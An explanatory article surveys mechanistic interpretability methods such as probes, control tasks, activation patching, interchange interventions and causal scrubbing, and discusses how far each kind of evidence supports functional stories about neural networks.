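# Testing intuitive functional stories about neural networks against causal evidence

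## What is a functional story about a neural network, and what would test it?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers choose how the steps connect. A training procedure then adjusts the weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that control the steps, to improve the network's outputs on many examples. Nobody decides what the intermediate steps should be for, so researchers have to study a trained network to learn how it works. They call this work mechanistic interpretability.

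Many reported findings about neural networks are functional stories, which are claims in everyday or algorithmic words about what a network or one of its parts does and how. One is that a network trained only on lists of game moves represents the board internally. If so, when a researcher alters the network's representation of one square, the network should offer moves that fit the altered board. Another is that a language model writing verse chooses its rhyme word before it starts the line. If a researcher replaces that word with a different one inside the network, the words leading up to the rhyme should change too. An older story is that image networks combine edges into shapes and shapes into objects, which predicts that disabling the edge detectors will severely impair the shape detectors that depend on them.

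A correct story can be very useful. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, give the example of CLIP, an image model that would label an apple a phone if someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability testing had not predicted this. When researchers looked inside the model, they found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the behaviour easy to explain and predict.

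### The parts of a transformer

A neural network is made of layers, each of which takes in numbers from earlier layers and passes new ones on. The numbers a network computes while processing an input are its activations. Unlike the network's weights, activations change from one input to the next. A neuron is a single slot in a layer that holds one activation.

Most of the language models that researchers study are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, which describes a tool that lets non-experts run interpretability experiments. Each token position begins with a vector, a list of numbers that stands for the token, and every layer adds something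 to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself; the layers read from it and write to it, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later one deletes it. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell,$$

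where the two added terms are the outputs of the layer's two parts. The attention part consists of several attention heads, which move information from some token positions to others, always from earlier in the text to later. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position separately and transforms what it finds there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, also connect MLP layers with the recall of facts. Because the stream is a running sum, a researcher can single out one component's contribution, remove or replace it, and let the later layers run on the altered total.

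After the final layer, unembedding turns the last vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model samples its next token using those scores. The logit lens applies the same step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to get the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. In a typical example, a twelve-layer model reads the sequence A B C A B, and the token C enters the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and ranks first by the final layer.

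Such a readout may misrepresent the model's reasoning, because the unembedding step fits the format of the last layer and earlier layers may store information in a different format. Readouts from early layers are especially doubtful. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) compared the logit lens with the tuned lens, a variant that first learns a translation for each layer, and the two gave quite different results at the early layers. The tuned lens mostly returned very common tokens, while the logit lens mostly returned tokens from outside the thousand most common, probably just because most of the vocabulary lies there.

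### Four tools

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. The researcher records activations on many inputs, labels each input (for example, by whether a sentence contains a negation), trains the classifier on some of the examples and tests it on the rest. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form the classifier can read, but not whether the network uses it. Similarly, a doctor can judge a patient's excitement from the pulse, but this doesn't show that the patient uses the pulse to decide what to do. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, since it may be in a form the classifier can't read. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but a simple decoder could extract it only after much further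 processing.

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution and measures what the network can no longer do. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists several ways to do this, including replacing the component's activation with zero, its average, random values, or its value on another input. If the behaviour collapses, the network needed that component, at least under the kind of replacement used. Barez and colleagues express this as the fraction of performance lost, and recommend comparing it with the loss from ablating random components of the same size, since almost any large enough ablation does some harm. The loss does not show what the component contributed, just as a light going out when a fuse is pulled does not show that the fuse produces light. A small loss also does not prove that the component was unused, because another part may do the same job.

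In *activation patching*, a researcher copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. If the second run then gives the first run's answer, the copied activations caused the change. Lincroft and colleagues used a prompt about the city where the Colosseum stands, which the model normally completes with "Rome". They took the layer 20 activation at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and copied it into the Colosseum run at the same layer. The answer became "Paris". The logit lens had ranked "France" first for that activation and "Paris" only third, so the lens alone would have been a poor guide to the patch's effect.

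*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of patching, denoising and noising. In denoising, the researcher copies activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not, to find which activations are enough to restore it. In noising, the researcher copies activations from the run without the behaviour into the run with it, to find which are necessary for it. Neither method shows which piece of information caused the effect, because a patch copies everything stored at that location.

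*Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations to push behaviour one way. For example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request. This shows that refusal responds to the intervention, but not how the model normally produces refusals. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that a direction that works need not be the only way the model represents refusal, or a complete account of it.

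Ablation, patching and steering all come down to one subtraction, which Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write as

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2)).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $z$ is the part of the network under study, $z_1$ is its natural value, $z_2$ is the value the researcher replaces it with, and $m$ is a measure of the output, such as the probability of "Rome". IE stands for indirect effect. The result depends on all of these choices, so "this head matters" is shorthand for a claim about a particular replacement, metric and set of inputs.

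### How far a claim can reach

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals about a single case. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on a higher one. Functional stories need a slightly different ladder because they claim more than that one thing causes another.

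1. *The information is present.* A probe on some layer predicts whether the model will refuse. This is compatible with the layer having no part in the decision, since some earlier concept could be driving both the layer's activations and the refusal.
2. *The network uses it.* Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. Many philosophers reserve the word "representation" for states that pass this test; *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses one such "use criterion", due to Harding, which ties it to a particular task.
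3. *The network uses it in the way the story describes.* Mueller and colleagues contrast a model that refuses because it has picked up on toxicity with one that reacts to surface cues, such as the mention of certain demographic groups. Interfering with the relevant activations would change refusals in both models. To separate the two stories, a researcher needs inputs on which they disagree, say a harmless question that names one of those groups, and an intervention whose result each story predicts differently.
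4. *The story holds beyond the inputs tested.* A mechanism that accounts for refusals on a researcher's list of prompts may fail on a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the model's safeguards.

The gaps between these claims show up in practice. Joshi and colleagues cite accurate probes whose directions failed to steer behaviour reliably, and circuits (subsets of components said to carry out one behaviour) that proved brittle when the inputs changed. The third claim is most of what makes a functional story interesting, and no tool can establish it alone. Researchers try to establish it with interchange interventions and causal scrubbing, which extend patching to a whole story at once.

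### Why the story comes first

Researchers need a guess before they can use any of these tools. A probe needs a label, a patch needs two inputs that differ in something the researcher suspects matters, and a steering direction has to be a direction for something. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) showed what happens when experimenters intervene without a good guess, even on a system whose workings engineers understand completely.

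The study simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its "behaviours". It disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Losing some of the rest stopped only one game. Those transistors belong to simple general-purpose parts, such as adders, that one game needed while starting up and the others did not, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

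Observing the chip's activity was no more informative. A few transistors switched on and off closely in step with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the authors knew that none of the five they displayed had a direct role in setting it. A statistical summary of the whole chip's activity correctly identified its clock signal and the signal for reading and writing memory, but gave little idea of how the chip processes information.

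Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a chip is not a brain. It also differs from a trained network, because engineers designed it and it has far less redundancy. But the lesion result was causally sound, since removing the transistor did stop the game. The error was in the functional story, which used the wrong vocabulary by describing the transistor as "needed for Donkey Kong." Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more if they could have made the chip repeat one arithmetic operation, and that someone who already understood binary numbers might look for an adder and find it. They thought testing the right structure would be fairly easy once someone had thought of it.

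So stories have to come first, but in practice they have often stayed unchecked for years, partly because checking them took a lot of resources. Mueller and colleagues trace the history. A founding 1986 paper on training neural networks used a network small enough for researchers to inspect every weight. As networks grew, researchers turned to visualisations, which were good for generating ideas, and later to probes, but they often did not verify the claims they based on probes causally. Interventions on activations began to be widely used only around 2017 and 2018.

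Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, concluded that the field leaned too heavily on intuition. One of their cases is the saliency map, a heatmap laid over an image and meant to mark the parts that mattered to the network's decision. When other researchers scrambled a network's weights or trained it on shuffled labels, several popular methods produced nearly the same maps as before. Many of these maps resembled the output of a plain edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. The maps look convincing because people find edges meaningful and expect to see them.

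Leavitt and Morcos's other example is the single neuron with an appealing label. One language network had a "sentiment neuron" that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, but ablating it barely affected the network's ability to classify sentiment. Some studies found that ablating selective neurons did no more damage than ablating neurons with no obvious meaning, while another, on linguistic features, found that it did more. Leavitt and Morcos also noted that ablating a neuron in a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to learn such neurons. In separate work, they therefore trained image networks with a penalty that discouraged neurons from specialising in particular classes. These networks performed about as well as networks trained without the penalty, and sometimes better.

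Leavitt and Morcos regard intuition as an indispensable first step, but they want researchers to turn it into hypotheses that could fail. They illustrate this with a series of examples. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of what networks do is very weak, because no result could count against it. Predicting that such neurons exist is a little better, though finding them would explain hardly anything. Predicting that accuracy will drop when someone ablates them is better again, since it specifies a cause and an experiment. The strong version predicts that ablating curve-selective neurons will hurt performance on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival hypothesis that the network spreads the feature across many neurons, in which case removing the shared direction should do more damage than removing any single neuron.

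By that standard, "the model plans its rhymes" is a very weak hypothesis. A strong one would specify where the network holds the chosen word, what change a researcher will make there, and which earlier words in the line should change as a result. It would also predict what should happen if the model instead finds a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that causal work now more often offers weakly to moderately falsifiable hypotheses, which is closer to what Leavitt and Morcos asked for. It also argues that a fully falsifiable claim would need a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects, and clear criteria for failure, and that structural limitations of current causal methods make these hard to achieve.

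## Why is finding information inside a network not enough?

Many functional stories begin with a probe that predicts a word's part of speech or a city's longitude from a network's activations with high accuracy. This accuracy is not enough to show that the network represents grammar or geography, because the probe may have learned the task from its own training examples, the answer may be predictable from the input alone, or the network may hold the information without using it. Researchers have built checks for each of these problems, and several well-known results look weaker when these checks are applied.

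### When the probe does the work

Suppose a probe labels the words in a sentence as nouns, verbs and so on with 97% accuracy. A flexible classifier could reach that accuracy by recognising individual words and memorising the usual label for each, in which case the result is poor evidence that the network encodes grammar. To measure how well a probe can memorise labels, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as a preposition, for example. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to encode these random labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control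 task.

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, scored almost the same on the real tags (97.2%) but 71.2% on the random ones. Shrinking the larger probe's hidden layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy on the random tags to 80.6% and barely reduced its accuracy on the real ones.

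ELMo's layers also ranked differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer (96.6%) than on the first, and barely more accurate than on an untrained network (96.3%). But its selectivity was highest on the second layer, at 31.4 points, compared with 26.0 on the first and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identities are harder to recover from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely on something closer to grammar.

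Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task makes "love" always a noun or always a verb, unlike real language, and that a pure memoriser would be the best model for the task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier reached 74% on a control task. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe, because a probe can match a word to its memorised label only if the activations identify the word.

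Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the baseline for probes, but newer work often omits such checks. Many studies now find a direction without training a classifier, by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from those on a contrasting set. This method leaves little room for memorising, but a direction can still score well by chance. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) describes its subfield as lacking the discipline of the older probing literature, and checks its own directions against shuffled labels and random directions.

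### When the input gives the answer away

A probe that memorises nothing can still score well if the answer is obvious from the input. One published study tested whether Llama-2, a language model from Meta, represents the locations of named places, and one of the names was "Iowa's Dallas County". That name includes the state, so a probe hardly needs a map inside the model to estimate the county's location.

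Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe score with two reference points. The floor is the score that a predictor reaches from a deliberately crude description of the input, without access to the network. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that the probe recovers is

$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

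For places around the world, the published probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 had an $R^2$ of 0.91, meaning that its predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in coordinates. Garg trained a separate predictor on only the counts of two- to four-character fragments in each name, and it reached an $R^2$ of 0.61. Spelling alone could therefore account for two thirds of the probe's raw score. With the ceiling set to 1, $U = (0.91 - 0.61)/(1 - 0.61) = 0.77$, so the probe still recovered about three quarters of what spelling left unexplained.

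| What the probe predicts | Floor | Published score | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |
| Truth (trained on number comparisons, tested on translations) | 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 94% / 94% |
| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | headroom too small |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | headroom too small |

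*Scores are $R^2$ for places and accuracy for the rest. Where there are two, the smaller Llama-2 model comes first.*

The claim about world geography holds up fairly well under this test, but the one about New York does not. The original study suggested that larger models might form maps of individual cities. But the names of New York locations often contain boroughs and numbers, and a predictor given only the spelling of the names did about as well as the probe on the larger model and better than the probe on the smaller one. The larger model may have a map of the city, or it may just use the same cues better than the smaller model does.

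The results on truth are more mixed than the table suggests. Another study had reported a direction in Llama-2's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Wording alone did little to predict which statements were true on most of its datasets, but it gave the right answer at least 97% of the time on two that compare numbers. Tests across datasets are more informative, because wording cues learned on one usually don't carry over to another. A probe trained on both number datasets scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish–English translations, where predictions from wording were at chance. But a probe trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones was right just 7% of the time on the 13-billion-parameter model, so it must have learned some systematic feature other than truth.

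Probes for user attributes showed almost nothing beyond what the text already revealed. The published probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations with 94–98% accuracy, but a classifier that saw only the words and letter fragments of the conversation did about as well on all four. The conversations came from language models playing users with a given attribute, so the attribute was in the text by design. Garg notes that the chat model may still represent its user, but these conversations can't settle the question. The same comparison also separates the published claims about an Othello-playing network, since a linear probe for black and white discs scores below its baseline and one for "mine" and "theirs" scores far above it.

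The ceiling matters most when someone compares scores between datasets. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, which requires inferring how much the true effect varies from study to study. On noisier data, the probe's $R^2$ for the studies' combined precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of headroom recovered went from 78% to 82%. The score fell because the data had become less informative, rather than because the representation had broken down, and the transformer still extracted about the same share of the available information.

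In that experiment Garg could calculate the ceiling exactly. For the published probes on Llama-2 there was no way to estimate it, and setting it to 1 can only understate the share recovered. A better predictor could raise the floor and so lower the share. The percentages in the table are therefore approximate and depend on the choice of crude description.

### What untrained networks can do

A network with random weights is another useful baseline. It has learned nothing, so anything an analysis finds in it must come from the input, the architecture or the analysis itself.

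Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this baseline to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. Because there are often tens of thousands of features, they ask a language model to describe each one from the passages that activate it most, then test whether a language model can use the description to identify where the feature is active. Heap and colleagues did this for the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and for copies with randomised weights.

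The descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, especially in larger models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where the same word got a new random vector each time it appeared. So the scores reflect something real, but it can be as simple as which word is present. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in the random copies responded to only one or a few, which makes them very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained models. They cite work on chess in which sparse autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones, so the problem may depend on the kind of data.

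*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this is a general weakness of the field. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard software found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional situations, because the analysis hadn't been corrected for the huge number of comparisons. The paper reports a similar result with a randomly initialised BERT (a language model from Google). When 300 sentences from film reviews were run through it, a simple trained probe did better than chance at predicting whether each review was positive.

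The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and check whether the trained network's result stands out. Twenty copies are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, because a network no different from the copies would beat all twenty only one time in 21. When the paper applied this test to probes, some findings disappeared and the remaining effects were substantially smaller. The paper rightly calls the test a low bar, since beating a random network shows only that training made a difference.

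### When the network holds information it does not use

A probe could pass every check so far and still have found something irrelevant to the network's behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for this in *Amnesic Probing* by erasing the information a probe had found in BERT, a network that learns by filling in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the directions it relied on from the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations. For comparison, they also removed an equal number of random directions.

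A probe read a coarse version of part of speech from BERT with 92% accuracy. Erasing that information cut BERT's word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing random directions left it at 90%, so BERT was relying on the information. A probe could also read the start of a grammatical phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but erasing that information barely changed word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Some language models likewise hold readable information about a coming rhyme that they don't use. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had no detectable relation to how much BERT relied on the property, although six is a small sample.

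"Unused" here means unused at the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and erased phrase boundaries in the middle layers, BERT's predictions got somewhat worse, so BERT may use the boundaries earlier and just carry them through the later layers. The method also removes only the information a linear probe can read, and later layers sometimes recovered part of what it had erased. Because properties overlap, erasing one can damage another. When the researchers added the erased labels back and retrained the final step, performance mostly recovered, except on grammatical dependencies, for which they had removed 738 directions.

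Single neurons with appealing labels raise the same problem. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied units in image classifiers that respond mainly to one class, such as one kind of animal. They scored each unit as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activity for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average for all the others. A unit active for only one class scores 1. They then ablated units by setting them to zero and measured how much the network suffered.

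Morcos and colleagues found that highly selective units were no more important than the rest. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from disabling it was 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on small photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units mattered less, mostly because of the early layers. There was also no sign that selective units mattered more in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. These results show that a clear label is a bad guide to a unit's importance, but they don't settle whether curve detectors matter, because the study measured selectivity for whole classes, not for simpler features such as curves.

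### What probes are still good for

Probes are still useful. Elazar and colleagues use probing as the first step of their own method, since the probe supplies the directions that they erase. They add that if a probe does no better than chance, the network can't be using the information. That rule is too strong for a linear probe, but it's a sensible way to decide what to test first. Joshi and colleagues point out that interventions take many experiments and often need people to label the outputs. Garg likewise suggests working out the floor and ceiling before intervening, so that researchers know how much a probe score could have shown.

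Probes are a less reliable guide to where to intervene. With the target word hidden, a probe could read part of speech from BERT accurately only towards the last layers, but erasing this information also did great damage around layer 3. A researcher who intervened only where the probe scored best would have missed the effect at layer 3.

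## How can a whole story be tested, and not just one component?

Erasing part-of-speech information damaged BERT's predictions, which shows that BERT uses the information but not how. A functional story usually describes several steps and how they fit together. To test it, researchers need to predict how changing one step will affect the others.

### Comparing a network with a program

Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and never makes a mistake. It might add $a$ and $b$ first and then $c$ (story S), or $b$ and $c$ first and then $a$ (story T). Both orders always give the same answer, so checking the network's outputs can't show which story is right.

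*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses an adder like this to introduce a three-step method. The researcher writes the story as a small program, matches each variable in the program to a part of the network, and then swaps values between inputs in both the program and the network to see whether their outputs agree. If they agree for every swap, the program is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that gets the network's causes and effects right.

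Each of these swaps is an interchange intervention. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3), the source input is (4, 5, 9), and the researcher suspects that a location in the network holds the intermediate sum. They patch that location's activation from the source run into the base run. Under story S, the location holds $a+b$, which is 9 on the source, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. Under story T, it holds $b+c$, which is 14 on the source, so the output should be 1 + 14 = 15.

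An output of 12 counts against T, but it doesn't establish S. A location that held only $c$ would also give 12, because 1 + 2 + 9 = 12. The source (4, 5, 6) separates that possibility from S, though it would have been useless for separating S from T:

| Source input | Location holds $a+b$ | Location holds $b+c$ | Location holds only $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 9) | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 9 |

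*Predicted output on the base input (1, 2, 3) after the swap.*

Researchers therefore run many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the fraction of swaps where the network's output matches the program's:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(u,v)\in P} \mathbf{1}\big[N_{L\leftarrow v}(u) = A_{X\leftarrow v}(u)\big].$$

Here $P$ is the set of base and source pairs $(u,v)$. $N_{L\leftarrow v}(u)$ is the network's output on $u$ when location $L$ takes the activation it has on $v$, and $A_{X\leftarrow v}(u)$ is the program's output on $u$ when the matching variable $X$ takes the value it has on $v$. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. On a yes-or-no task, guessing can give an IIA of about 50%.

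Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with many words like "every", "some" and "not". Their program compares matching phrases and combines the results step by step. A network based on BERT reached 88% accuracy and partly matched the program's causal structure. An older type of network reached 46% and showed no such structure.

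A story can still be wrong about a network's mechanism when it correctly predicts the network's behaviour. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes networks that responded to every tested edit of their input images as a story predicted. But flipping an internal bit that, according to the story, should have redirected the output had no effect.

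### Finding where the network keeps a variable

A low IIA can mean that the story is wrong, or that the researcher looked in the wrong place. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that outputs "true" only when both of its inputs, $p$ and $q$, are true. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron contains a mixture of $p$ and $q$.

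Suppose the base input has $p$ false and $q$ true, and the source input has both true. Replacing $p$ in the program with its source value changes the answer to "true". Replacing the first neuron's activation with its source value leaves the network's output at −0.26, below the threshold of zero, so the answer stays "false". If the researcher first rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, $p$ has its own coordinate, and replacing that coordinate with its source value gives "true". The network therefore stores the two variables along separate directions in its activations rather than in separate neurons.

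In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns it from examples. For each pair of inputs, it replaces the base activation with

$$h' = R^{-1}\big((I-D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big),$$

where $R$ is the rotation, $I$ leaves a vector unchanged and $D$ keeps only the coordinates assigned to the variable. In words, it rotates both activations, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, and rotates back. The rest of the network then runs as usual. Training adjusts $R$ to bring the output closer to the program's prediction, while the network's weights and the program stay fixed.

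Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried this on a network that sees four objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They tested a program that works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Distributed alignment search found an alignment with 100% IIA for this program, while a brute-force search through groups of neurons reached only 60%. Another program, which just stores the first object, reached at most 55%. These figures are the best of three runs, scored on the same examples that trained the rotation. According to *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), later work extended the method to large language models.

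A second experiment shows why even 100% may not be enough. BERT judged pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The program had a variable for whether the first word entails the second (a taxi is a car), and one set of directions in BERT matched it perfectly. But Geiger, Wu and colleagues could split those directions into two parts that encoded the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 97–98%. Copying both words also copies their relation, so every prediction came true even though the directions encoded the words and not the relation. The same check on the matching-pairs network scored about 51%, so that network had computed whether the objects matched.

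The search can also raise IIA in a network that hasn't learned the task. In a randomly initialised network that performed at chance, the search couldn't raise IIA when the hidden layer was small. But IIA rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input, because there was then enough random structure for the search to exploit. Passing the test is even weaker evidence when the alignment is more flexible, a problem that *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines for non-linear alignments.

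### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually changes a value and checks that the output changes as predicted. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) instead makes only replacements that should not harm the network's performance if the story is right. In the adder, story S implies that the intermediate location holds the same value on (1, 2, 3) and (3, 0, 8), since $a+b$ is 3 in both. Copying the activation from the second input into the run on the first should leave the output at 6. If the location held $b+c$ instead, the output would be 1 + 8 = 9.

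A location that the network never uses would also pass this check, so causal scrubbing also replaces everything the story leaves out. If the network computes the answer somewhere else, this replacement destroys it. The full procedure is as follows.

1. The researcher writes the story as a graph of computations and matches each one to a part of the network.
2. They pick a reference input at random and work backwards from the output.
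3. For each part included in the story, they pick another random input on which the matching variable has the same value, and use that input to supply the activation. They apply the same rule to whatever feeds into that part, all the way back to the input.
4. For parts left out of the story, they use activations from inputs chosen completely at random.
5. They run the network on this patchwork, measure its loss (a score for how wrong its predictions are) against the correct answer for the reference input, and average over many repetitions.

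Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, prefers to replace a component's activations with ones from random inputs rather than with zeros or averages. This keeps the component's usual spread of values and removes only their connection with the current input, a connection that should be irrelevant if the component doesn't matter.

The score is the fraction of loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

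$L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the correct answers so that they no longer correspond to the network's outputs. If the model's normal loss is 3.0, the randomised loss is 4.0 and the scrubbed loss is 3.3, the score is (4.0 − 3.3)/(4.0 − 3.0) = 70%. This doesn't mean the story explains 70% of the mechanism. A scrubbed loss of 2.9 would even give a score of 110%. One of the method's developers later wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret these numbers, and couldn't say whether a middling score meant the story was mostly correct or basically wrong.

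Redwood Research tested the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. According to their story, two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. The story recovered 88% of the loss when it specified how the first two heads get their information, 84% when it specified this for the third head instead, and 72% when it specified both. A more detailed story allows more replacements and so has more chances to fail, which means that ranking a vague story above a detailed one on score alone is misleading. The method also exposed gaps in a simple account of induction heads.

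### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

Some stories begin with a circuit instead of a full program. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Their story is that the model finds the names, rules out the one that appears twice and outputs the other. They attributed this to a circuit of 26 attention heads.

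To test the circuit, they replaced every head outside it with its average activation on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. They then measured $F$, the average amount by which the correct name's logit exceeds the wrong one's. With $M$ for the whole model, $C$ for the circuit and $\setminus$ for removal, their three criteria are:

- *Faithfulness*: the circuit performs like the model, so $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small.
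- *Completeness*: the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, so $|F(M\setminus K)-F(C\setminus K)|$ stays small whichever set $K$ of the circuit's components the researcher removes from both.
- *Minimality*: the circuit contains nothing unnecessary, so for each component $v$ there is some set $K$ of other components whose removal makes $v$ matter, giving a large $|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$.

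A model could contain two copies of the same mechanism, either of which is enough for the task. A circuit with only the first copy is perfectly faithful but incomplete. Removing that copy from both the model and the circuit shows this, because the model still works and the circuit doesn't. A circuit with both copies is complete, but removing part of one copy has no effect while the other is intact. The minimality test therefore removes other components first.

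GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the name to the output, other heads took over and $F$ fell by only 5%. The circuit of 26 heads, which includes these backups, was fairly faithful. Its $F$ was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the model's performance. A simpler circuit without the backups was even closer to the model, with a gap of 0.1, but removing random sets of heads easily showed that it was incomplete. The larger circuit passed this test but failed when the researchers searched for the most revealing sets, which produced gaps of up to 3.09.

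Every head in the larger circuit passed the minimality test, though some accounted for as little as 1% of the original $F$. Other published circuits contain more unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) reports that removing 20% of the connections from two of them had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

All three criteria concern which components matter, and a circuit could meet them even if researchers had misdescribed what each head does. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested a prediction of the story. If the model rules out whichever name appears twice, repeating the correct name as well should cause more errors. When they added a sentence repeating the correct name, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the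 figure was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

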